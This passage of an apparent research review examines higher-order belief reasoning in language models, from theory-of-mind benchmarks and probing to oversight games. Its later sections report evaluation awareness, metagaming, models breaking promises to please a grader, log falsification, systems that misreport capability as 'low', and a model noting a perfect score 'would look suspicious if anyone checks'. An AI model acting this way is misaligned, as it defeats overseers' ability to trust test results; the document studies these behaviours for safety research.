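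HOPTOM's 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots. Each plot has ten variants with different names, objects and wording, so one odd phrase can't determine the result. But the published averages pool the variants, so they don't show how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many tests of this kind, but that simple changes to the format can disrupt their performance.

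### Internal states that track beliefs

When a language model processes a story, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often look for beliefs in these activations by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether, for example, the main character is mistaken.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed models for the beliefs of a main character and of an all-knowing reader. They could decode both, but the activations were biased towards the reader's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found the same imbalance in how models respond to prompt changes. The representation of the reader's view stays fairly stable, whereas that of the character's belief shifts even with changes that should make no difference. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*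 (2025) extended probing to a model that takes video as input, and the probes could again separate true from false beliefs.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example, though one that does not involve other agents. A small model predicted the output of a random process with hidden states. A probe could recover the ideal probabilities for those states from the model's activations, but replacing the activations did not change the model's predictions in the expected way.

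Researchers therefore also change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Zhu and colleagues shifted activations along the directions their probes had found, which changed how well the models did on belief questions. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that does this kind of research, reports separate groups of components for a model's own judgement and for the beliefs it attributes to others. Amplifying one group could steer the answer towards the corresponding point of view.

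An intervention can also raise a model's score without changing the beliefs the model attributes to characters. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered a small model and increased its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Their probes suggested that the steering had strengthened the processing of emotions and weakened analytical processes such as questioning, so it may have changed how the model approached the questions rather than which beliefs it attributed to characters.

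*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a mechanism. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. For example, in one story the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another, the first drink is tea, and the right answer is tea. The researchers copied activations from the end of the tea prompt into the same place in the coffee prompt.

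If the copied activations held the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". It did when the researchers copied them from the last of the model's layers. But when they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the wrong answer in the first story and didn't appear in the second. In those layers, the activations seem to hold a pointer meaning "the first drink", which the model later uses to find the word. The model uses a similar pointer when the story says that one character can see what the other does.

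This is strong evidence that the model uses an internal state to answer, because the researchers predicted an odd wrong answer and the model gave it. They tested 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. The questions were only first-order, so the results don't show whether pointers can lead to other pointers to represent longer chains.

You and colleagues tested more deeply nested beliefs in two models whose internals can be inspected, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked each model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When the model had originally answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question made that answer over 100,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter version of the question had little effect.

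The models' mistakes show the opposite pattern. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In most of these errors, the answer depended mainly on the paragraph for the shorter question, and hiding the paragraph the model should have used had almost no effect.

In a further experiment, You and colleagues took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name and swapped the activations at that name. This often changed the model's answer. The information appeared to travel from each name to the end of the prompt without passing through the other names. They caution that the model might still represent some of the beliefs in between.

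A model may also encode a belief without acting on it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) edited the beliefs encoded in two models that make recommendations and checked whether the recommendations changed exactly when they should. One model scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other scored 0.52, so its recommendations seem to hardly depend on the belief that the researchers could read and edit.

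### Playing against recursive opponents

Many models that predict other people's beliefs correctly in words don't act on those predictions. To study this gap, Xie and colleagues tested models in their repeated game of hide-and-seek against the recursive agents of order 0, 1 and 2. Each match had 50 rounds, with one point for winning a round and minus one for losing it. The researchers could look up each opponent's exact belief about the model's next move and the exact probability of the opponent's next move, so they could separately measure the model's score, its forecast of the opponent's move, and its report of the opponent's belief.

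The tests also included simpler opponents, such as one that repeats a move after a win and switches after a loss. A model trained by trial and error scored 38 points per match against this opponent as seeker and 33 as hider, but only about 1 point in either role against the order-2 opponent. It had learned to exploit an obvious pattern, which a player can do without modeling the opponent's beliefs.

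Larger models did not reliably do better. Against the order-2 opponent, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost by more than the 3-billion-parameter version. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on examples of good moves improved its result from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. But against GPT-5.4, the trained model still lost by about 15 points as hider.

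Xie and colleagues then tested whether a model that plays better also has more accurate information about its opponent. They used a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had improved in both roles and had learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own. On six recorded histories, its reports of the opponent's belief and its forecasts of the opponent's moves were both less accurate than always answering 0.5. The belief reports had a mean squared error of 0.016, equivalent to being off by about 0.13 in a probability, compared with 0.011 for always answering 0.5.

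A seeker can play better despite bad forecasts because there are only two moves. It makes the same choice whether it thinks the opponent will go left with probability 0.51 or 0.99.

Another method trained the 7-billion-parameter model directly on examples to predict the probability of the opponent's next move, and its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. During this training, the model always received a description of the opponent, including its type and settings. On a new set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description missing from half of the examples reduced the error without the description to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description always present. The gain was limited to opponents of order 1 and 2, and the forecasts for order 2 were still not clearly better than always answering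 0.5.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, though older than the GPT-6 Sol used in the story tests, had a similar difficulty. Given the opponent's exact rules, it computed very nearly the right probability in 52 of 54 cases. When it had only the history to work from, its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always answering 0.5, with an error of 0.027 against 0.013. Asking it to report this belief before making a forecast did not clearly improve the forecast.

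The most informative experiment replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one, which raised the share of rounds in which it chose the best move from 67% to 96%. GPT-5.4 could therefore use a second-order belief once it had one. The result doesn't show that it simulates its opponent, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a short rule is enough. For example, if a hider expects the seeker to look on the left, the hider will probably hide on the right, so the seeker should look there.

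A separate model trained on such opponents forecast their moves much more accurately than GPT-5.4, so the histories did contain usable information. But the comparison favours the trained model, which had seen many examples, while GPT-5.4 had to recognise an unfamiliar kind of opponent from at most nine rounds. The experiment with true beliefs also covered only six matches, and all the results come from a single game.

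### Depth estimated from choices

Other researchers estimate a model's level of reasoning from its choices, which can be compared with the levels of human players. *General Social Agents* (2025) cites an analysis of many experiments which implies that level 1 is the most common among people and that 90% of people are between levels 0 and 3.

In one popular game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players guess 22 and level-3 players guess 15. Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that people typically start near 37, whereas an earlier study found that leading models guess around 18.

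A guess of 18 could come from level 2 or 3 reasoning, or from a single step of reasoning by a player who had read about such experiments and expected an average of 27. *CHBench*, a 2025 benchmark that fits models' choices to a mixture of up to four levels, cannot resolve this ambiguity when different levels lead to the same choice.

Teo's own experiments, reported so far only in a working draft, used Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one, the models played a game in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common pot. People usually pay in less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop in the last round even when it was announced as the last. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the general kind of game and doesn't revise it during play. A trained preference for cooperation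 would also explain the results.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) avoids both familiar games and ambiguous choices. In one of its four games, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for being exactly 2 below the other, or 8 for being exactly 1 below. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Another game has a less regular sequence, beginning 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, so a model can't succeed just by subtracting the same number each time.

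Four models played in two conditions. In one, they were told the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and had to respond to it. In the other, they saw 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the four models' choices matched the target exactly. For the second condition, the rates are from the least noisy set of past moves.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past moves |
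|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

The first condition shows that models can work through as many as ten best responses in a row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in this condition. It calculated the individual steps correctly but tended to stop one step short when the opponent's level was high. The instructions told the models how far to go, so these results don't show that a model would reason this deeply unprompted.

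A player can succeed in the second condition with one step of reasoning, whatever the opponent's level. For example, an opponent that keeps naming 60 is at level 5, but a player only has to name 58 to beat it.

Failure in this condition is also hard to interpret because the opponents sometimes make mistakes. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, a level-1 opponent makes its intended move about 96% of the time. In the game about demands, the same formula gives only about 41%, and the opponent's other moves are usually lower demands. Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply because it undercuts the intended 19 by one. But 18 earns about 5.9 points on average against the moves this opponent actually makes, while 15 earns about 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the record would therefore be marked wrong, which may explain some of the very low scores.

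### Written reasoning as evidence

Models are much more accurate on HOPTOM when they reason before answering, so the text they write clearly helps them reach an answer. But it may not be a full account of which beliefs they considered or how they reached the answer. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models relied on features of a prompt that their explanations never mentioned, or justified answers they had already reached.

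In the paper's own experiments, when a model was told its opponent's level, its written belief about the opponent usually matched its choice. When the models saw past moves instead, their beliefs and choices no longer matched at the lowest and highest opponent levels. They described a level-0 opponent correctly but played several levels too high. They identified a level-9 opponent almost exactly but made the level-0 choice in 64 of 80 trials.

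Xie and colleagues found a mismatch within a model's written reasoning. They asked an untrained 7-billion-parameter model to predict the opponent's next move, then state its own best move, and then give its final choice. The final choice always matched the stated best move, but when the model played as seeker, that move was the right response to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds.

A model may take the opponent's beliefs into account without mentioning them. Zhang and Sarkar found that models shown past moves were more accurate in trials where their text mentioned what the opponent expected. They treat this as a benefit of such reasoning, but the models may have written more about the opponent in easier trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the opponent's expectations least often, in 6% of trials, yet by their figures it was right about 21% of the time overall, compared with 17%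 to 18% for the other three models. A single language model judged all the texts, so its misreadings could affect these numbers.

Internal measurements are also inconclusive, because the results depend on when researchers take them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) probed an agent's internal state for its location in a small grid world. The probe found the exact square 35% of the time before the agent reasoned and 13% afterwards. The agent may have lost track of where it was, or it may have encoded the location in a way the probe couldn't read.

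### Which representations fit the results

Results so far don't show whether a model generates beliefs of every order or stops at some fixed depth beyond the tested range. The story tests end at the fifth order and the games at level 10, so a model of either kind could pass them all.

The drop in accuracy at higher orders doesn't prove that models have a depth limit. A model with no such limit that handled each character in the chain correctly 73.5% of the time, the average first-order score on HOPTOM, would score 54%, 40%, 29% and 21% at the next four orders. The actual averages were 45%, 44%, 20% and 22%. However, Gemma's tendency to answer a shorter question suggests that it often stops early, although not always at the same depth.

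The internal evidence is more informative about how models store beliefs. Hiding the paragraphs that the intermediate beliefs are based on hardly affected the models' answers, though one would expect it to if the models represented each order of belief separately. The models seem to keep track of who saw what and look up the relevant event when asked. That is closer to generating beliefs from a compact description, but the experiments can't rule out stored beliefs that the interventions missed.

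You and colleagues also had a language model read each story once and write a compact list of events, noting who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then used this list to answer questions of any order. Average accuracy was 70% at the fourth order and 81% at the fifth, with no steady decline as the chains got longer. When the program instead worked backwards through each character's own beliefs, accuracy over all the prose-story questions fell by 40 percentage points. The lists have to include who knows about whose knowledge, as a finite type model does. The program follows the chain of beliefs, so the result doesn't show that a language model can do so alone.

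All the characters in HOPTOM are certain of their beliefs, so a belief of any order is a single location. The tests therefore don't involve the distributions over distributions that make higher-order beliefs take so much memory to store. Xie and colleagues tested degrees of belief, but only at the second order.

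## Modelling strategic reasoning between developers and AI systems

A developer who tests an AI system has to judge what its answers reveal, which depends partly on why the system gave them. The answers also affect whether people deploy, retrain or restrict the system. A system with beliefs about its overseers (the people and programs that test, grade or monitor it) could therefore use those beliefs when choosing an answer.

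### Conduct and the beliefs that could explain it

Systems with very different beliefs can give the same answer. For each explanation of a system's behavior, the table lists the minimum the system would have to believe for that explanation to be correct.

| Explanation | Belief it requires | Order |
|---|---|---|
| The system does the task as asked | None about the overseer | None |
| It is more careful because it thinks this is a test | "This is a test" | First |
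| It picks an answer for the conclusion the overseer will draw | "The overseer will take this answer as a sign of low capability" | Second |
| It allows for an overseer who expects strategic answers | "The overseer thinks I know this is a test" | Third |

The belief that one is being tested is first-order because the test, including its rules and purpose, is part of the world. The belief in the last row can be one order higher. An overseer who suspects the system of tailoring its answers to the overseer's conclusions has a third-order belief, so a system that takes that suspicion into account needs a fourth-order belief.

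Training can produce the behavior in every row without any of these beliefs. Suppose graders gave higher marks to modest answers whenever a question looked like an exam. The system may then permanently give modest answers to such questions. An observer might think it wants graders to underrate it, when it has only learned to match one style of question with one style of answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes a similar point, that a model can reliably earn a high reward without reasoning about the reward process or even representing it.

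Two arguments still support using belief terms. Harsanyi defined a player's probabilities by the player's choices, and by that standard a system that consistently chooses as if it had a belief does have that belief. Belief terms also help predict how a system will behave in new situations. A system that gives modest answers because of what it expects its overseer to conclude from them should stop once it learns that nobody will read them, whereas a system that gives them out of habit should continue.

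The case against using belief terms here is that a belief, as a probability distribution, has to be reasonably stable, and what systems write about their situation often isn't. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), studies "metagaming", in which models reason about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario they are in. Some models used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably or went back and forth between them. In places the reasoning became so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in a test. Belief terms are also easy to overuse, since a single answer usually fits several rows of the table and an observer can always explain it by adding another order of belief.

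Both sides of this argument accept that an experiment can help. If a belief explains some behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on models from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

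The model learns the grader's preference from documents rather than from the prompt, for two reasons. A model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt, and it might recognise the claim as part of a test and respond to being tested instead. The documents describe preferences but don't demonstrate the task, so a copy of the model has to connect what it has learned with the choice in front of it. This makes a simple habit a less likely explanation for its choice.

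| Model | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later model followed the grader rather than the leadership in both conditions. The 87% rate is close to the rate before the documents, so most of the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier model broke fewer promises than before in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents draw attention to honesty. Neither model had gone through safety training, so these rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

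This is good evidence that something very like a belief guides the later model's choice. But the belief is about which behaviour earns a reward, and the grader here is an automated process with a fixed rule. A belief about that rule is first-order, like a belief about how a vending machine works, because the model doesn't need to think that the grader believes anything.

### Evidence of evaluation awareness

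Most research on what systems believe about their overseers concerns evaluation awareness. The most widely quoted figures come from work that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. One part of o3's training aimed only at capability and included no alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. During that part, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming in the wider sense increased there too.

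Later figures vary widely. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found a rate of 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. These percentages come from different sets of tests, so they don't form a single trend.

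They also count only what models write, which can mislead. In both versions of one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below it would. Over the course of training, the model wrote more about evaluation only in the version where a high score would block deployment. What the model writes seems to reflect when a test matters to its choice, rather than whether it knows it is being tested.

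A fall in the rate is just as hard to interpret. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write its reasoning down.

Li and colleagues questioned models directly instead of relying on spontaneous remarks. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model and averaged the answers into a score. They computed the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, which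 is 0.5 for a model that guesses. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared.

Some of this depends on which model wrote the records from real use. Every model Li and colleagues examined rated records by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. They partly correct for this. Their results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but a model that isn't asked may never consider whether it is being tested.

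Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same distinction in the activations of six open models. A probe could separate test prompts from ordinary chats in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But more than 93% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which answers did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. When the researchers shifted the activations of three of the models towards the "test" side, those models more often wrote about being tested.

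The probe may partly detect differences in topic and tone between test questions and ordinary chats, so its results alone don't establish that the models know more than they say. The intervention is stronger evidence of this, since it changed what the models wrote about evaluation in particular.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model wrote so often about being tested.

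Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for metagaming in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations within OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in real use.

### Looking for beliefs above the first order

Evaluation awareness is a first-order belief, and most ways of measuring it cannot detect higher-order beliefs. A typical example is the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), which is based on signs that a model thinks it is in a test or a simulation, even if the model is unsure. A model could get the highest score without having any view about what the testers believe.

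Some written reasoning sounds second-order but probably isn't. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents had to say how much time they wanted, and some had no time left before their deadline. One wrote, "Let me think about what the grader expects here." Here "expects" means "requires", as when a teacher expects an essay by Friday. The agent is working out the marking rule, which is a fact about the world rather than a belief held by the grader. Much the same applies to METR's August 2026 report that agents in a security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how its scorer worked.

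A better example comes from one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's transcripts. The model had instructions not to write code for intermediate steps. It considered whether its overseers would know if it did, decided that they would, and followed the instruction. At least in the transcript, this second-order belief about what the overseers would know determined the model's choice. Højmark and colleagues quote another example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model reasoned about what a checker would conclude, saying that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

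The closest thing to a third-order belief appears in transcripts that Højmark and colleagues include as a warning about their own method. When a prompt described a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's, one model called the grader's preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. To set such a trap, a tester has to suspect that the model acts on its beliefs about the grader. A model that understood this would have a belief about the tester's belief about its own beliefs. But the rule "if the grader and the developer disagree, side with the developer" leads to the same choice without nested beliefs, and a model could have learned that rule from text about such tests.

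Højmark and colleagues state that they selected these transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show that such reasoning occurs but not how often. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a reply to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, questions the usual reading that the published transcripts show metagaming.

Stronger evidence would need an experiment that changes a second-order belief and nothing else. For example, researchers could give two copies of a model the same information about a test and its consequences, but lead one to believe that the overseer already thinks it is highly capable and the other to believe that the overseer does not. If the copies answered differently, the difference would have to come from their beliefs about the overseer's belief. None of the studies above does this. The hide-and-seek experiments came close. GPT-5.4 chose much better in that game once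 it received its opponent's true belief, but the researchers supplied the belief and the opponent was a simple program.

So there is good evidence that models have first-order beliefs about tests and graders, and that these beliefs affect what they do. The evidence for second-order beliefs is written statements, some of which fit the model's choice. A few transcripts might involve third-order beliefs.

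### A developer who sees only the report

The developer has the opposite problem of deciding how far to trust a system that may or may not reason about the developer's conclusions. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the payoffs from the capability test in Foxabbott and colleagues' example. Deploying is worth 1 to the developer if the system's capability is low and −5 if it is high, and not deploying is worth 0. The developer sees only the system's report.

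Suppose high capability has a prior probability of 0.3. With probability q, the system is of a kind that always reports "low". Otherwise it reports the truth. A report of "high" can then come only from a truthful system with high capability, so the developer doesn't deploy. A report of "low" comes from every system with low capability (0.7) and from the always-"low" systems with high capability (0.3q), so

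```
P(high | report "low") = 0.3q / (0.7 + 0.3q)
```

If this probability is p, deploying is worth (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p, which is positive when p is below 1/6. In terms of q, the probability of facing an always-"low" system, this condition is 1.8q < 0.7 + 0.3q, or q < 7/15. The developer should therefore deploy after a report of "low" if q is below about 0.47.

With a prior of 0.1, the answer no longer depends on q. Even if every system reports "low", so that the report carries no information, the probability of high capability stays at 0.1 and the developer deploys. In general, for a prior h, the limit on q is (1 − h)/(5h), and there is no limit when h is below 1/6.

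| Prior probability of high capability | Deploy after "low" if q is |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Anything |
| 0.2 | Below 0.80 |
| 0.3 | Below 0.47 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.20 |

We can also calculate the value of learning which kind of system this is. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and q is 0.4. Without this information, the developer deploys after "low" and gets 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.1 on average. With it, the developer trusts the truthful systems, which gives 0.7, and does not deploy the others, which gives 0. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the information is worth 0.32. With a prior of 0.1, the information is worth nothing, because the developer would deploy both kinds of system after "low". Research into how a system reasons about its overseers can therefore be very valuable in one evaluation and have no effect on the decision in another.

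If the always-"low" systems report "low" to influence what the developer concludes, then q is the developer's probability that the system reasons to the second order, and the developer's belief is third-order. The arithmetic is the same if these systems report "low" out of habit. The cause matters only when the developer changes the test. Suppose the developer announces that an independent team will also measure capability and that any false report will rule out deployment. A system that reasons about the developer's conclusions might now have a reason to tell the truth, while a system acting out of habit would still report "low". An estimate of q from the old test may therefore be wrong for the new one.

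Deeper reasoning doesn't always help the system. When q is above 7/15, the developer refuses to deploy it after either report, so the system can't change the outcome by foreseeing the refusal.

### Oversight as a game

Some formal models of oversight leave out beliefs about beliefs. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a trained agent with a fixed policy proposes actions one at a time. A control layer around the agent then either plays, which carries out the action, or asks. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can replace or stop the action only if the layer asks and the human oversees.

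Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the AI side can't benefit at the human's expense by acting alone. The first is that the interaction is a potential game, in which a single shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player changes policy. If the AI side gains by switching from "ask" to "play", the potential rises by the same amount. The human's payoff changes by that amount plus any change in a term for how the AI side's policy affects the human directly. The second condition is that this term doesn't fall when the human gets fewer requests, so the human can't end up worse off.

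The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give both sides the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If the two sides' payoffs can differ by up to δ, a weaker result holds, in which the human gains whenever the AI side gains more than 2δ. This helps little in the evaluation example, where the system prefers deployment regardless of its capability.

The state, the rules and both players' rewards are common knowledge, so neither player is uncertain about the other's preferences. The learning method requires less knowledge than this, because each player only adjusts its own policy to the rewards it receives.

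Overman and Bayati tried this with two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the AI side and one as the human, in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps in new tasks, the AI side learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the "human" to oversee 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The training rewarded only matching choices, so neither side needed any belief about the other's beliefs, although their behaviour could be read as each expecting the other to see the danger. It is not yet known whether the method works with real people in the human role.

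Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the four choices and adds private information on both sides. The AI knows how good its proposal is, and the human knows how much each outcome matters. (A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which actions don't affect the next situation, which makes the game easier to solve.)

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is damaged, which the operator can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and everyone initially gives damage a probability of 0.3. The operator therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed. A request for oversight costs 100.

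Suppose the robot finds damage. If the operator doesn't treat a request as information about the shelf, she still expects a gain of 49 and lets the robot continue. The robot foresees this, so it avoids the penalty for asking and brings down the shelf. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, the operator can infer the damage from a request, and she stops the robot. The robot isn't sure that she would, because there is a 0.5 probability that she never prefers a shutdown. Asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average when the shelf is damaged.

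For the request to work, the operator must have a belief about how the robot's requests depend on what it knows, and the robot must believe that she has this belief. Tong handles this by assuming common knowledge. The operator and the robot share a prior over the shelf's condition and the operator's preferences, both know the payoffs, and in the successful version they also share an understanding of what a request means. This makes the game a finite type model with two types on each side, and every higher-order belief follows from the prior.

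Common knowledge is a strong assumption, but a further calculation with Tong's numbers suggests that this example does not need all of it. If the robot gives probability r to the operator understanding the request, asking about a damaged shelf is worth 0.5 × r × 840 − 100, which is positive if r is above about 0.24. The robot would therefore still ask if it thought there was an even chance of being misunderstood. In the electronic mail game, a doubt of about one half was enough to stop both generals, because each would attack only if the probability of the other attacking was above 2/3.

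The operator can also be unsure of the robot. She stops it if she thinks the probability of damage is above 0.34, only slightly more than the prior of 0.3. Even if the robot also asked 80% of the time when the shelf was sound, a request would raise the probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.35, and she would still stop it. Both sides can be quite unsure of each other because an unnecessary request does little harm compared with a falling shelf. If asking did more harm, the protocol would depend more on what each side believes about the other.

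Tong also shows that the original problem can go away with repetition. If the robot keeps retrieving items from a damaged shelf, the operator sees accidents and becomes more suspicious. In the example, each attempt has a 90% chance of an accident that could not happen with a sound shelf, so the operator learns quickly, but only after an accident has happened.

### Evaluators who misjudge what a system did

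The robot's operator is aware of what she can't see, but evaluators may be confident and wrong. This matters when developers train a system on their ratings. Suppose an evaluator gives a system one point for each safety check they think it did. The system did six checks, but its summary leads the evaluator to believe it did ten, so they give it ten points. A learning program that treats the rating as based on what the system actually did will infer that six checks are worth ten points. A program that also has information about what the evaluator believed can work out the correct value of one point per check.

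The second program has a second-order belief, since it represents the evaluator's belief about the system's behaviour. Even a perfect model of the evaluator may leave some ambiguity. If evaluators always think that the system did all ten checks, the ratings never vary, and the program can't infer whether evaluators value the checks or something else they also see every time.

In practice, nobody has an exact model of what evaluators believe. An approach called belief model covering instead uses a broader model that is flexible enough to include the evaluator's beliefs. In the example, this model would allow for both evaluators who infer checks from the summary and those who read the full log. The drawback is that a model that can fit more beliefs can also fit more explanations of the same ratings. A preliminary proposal is to take the broader model from a language model's internal representations,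 which may already contain much of what people would infer from a summary.

This approach doesn't require common knowledge between the evaluator and the system. The evaluator only gives ratings, and the program interprets them. If evaluators knew that a program was correcting for their beliefs, they might rate differently to influence the correction, and the program would then need higher-order beliefs.

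### Rules that don't depend on higher-order beliefs

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, allow for hierarchies of any order. They consider a designer who sets rules and rewards for several AI agents without knowing what the agents want or can do. An agent's type consists of its available actions, its payoffs and its belief hierarchy. They build the hierarchy one order at a time, so that for agent i

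```
H_i^(k+1) = Δ( Θ × Π_{j≠i} ( A × U_j × H_j^k ) )
```

Here, Θ is the set of states of the world, A contains the possible sets of available actions, U_j contains agent j's possible payoffs and H_j^k contains its possible beliefs up to order k. The symbol Π combines these for all the other agents, and Δ means "all probability distributions over". So an agent's belief at each order is a distribution over the state and what the others can do, want and believe at the order below. Bergemann and colleagues keep only hierarchies in which the beliefs at different orders agree, and obtain a universal type space like that of Mertens and Zamir.

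They don't require a common prior. Agents must still agree with the designer on how likely each signal is in each situation, and must not rule out anything the designer considers possible. The second condition excludes a system like the one in Foxabbott and colleagues' example, which is certain that an honesty test is a capability test. It would allow a system that was only nearly certain.

Bergemann and colleagues build this space but argue for using as little of it as possible. They want rules that don't depend on the fine details of higher-order beliefs or require too much strategic reasoning from the agents. Current AI systems may not have sophisticated higher-order beliefs, though nobody knows for sure, and future systems may reason more deeply than people do. The full space serves as a benchmark for judging simpler rules.

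Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem about high-order doubts implies that a designer who slightly misjudges high-order beliefs may predict the wrong behaviour. With AI systems, the designer has poor information even about second-order beliefs.

The developer's decision shows what such a rule could look like (again with our own numbers). Suppose the prior is 0.3 and an independent check reveals the system's true capability but lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2. With the check, the developer deploys exactly the low-capability systems and gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on average, whatever q is. Relying on the report gives 0.7 − 1.5q, or 0 once q is above 7/15. The check is better if q is above about 0.13, and a developer without a good estimate of q may prefer it anyway because its average payoff is predictable. If the system turns out to be truthful, the developer gets 0.2 less with the check than by trusting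 the report.

The guarantee holds only if the check gives the right result regardless of how the system behaves. If a system can lower its measured capability by not trying, the outcome again depends on whether it has a reason to do so, and therefore on what it believes the developer will conclude.
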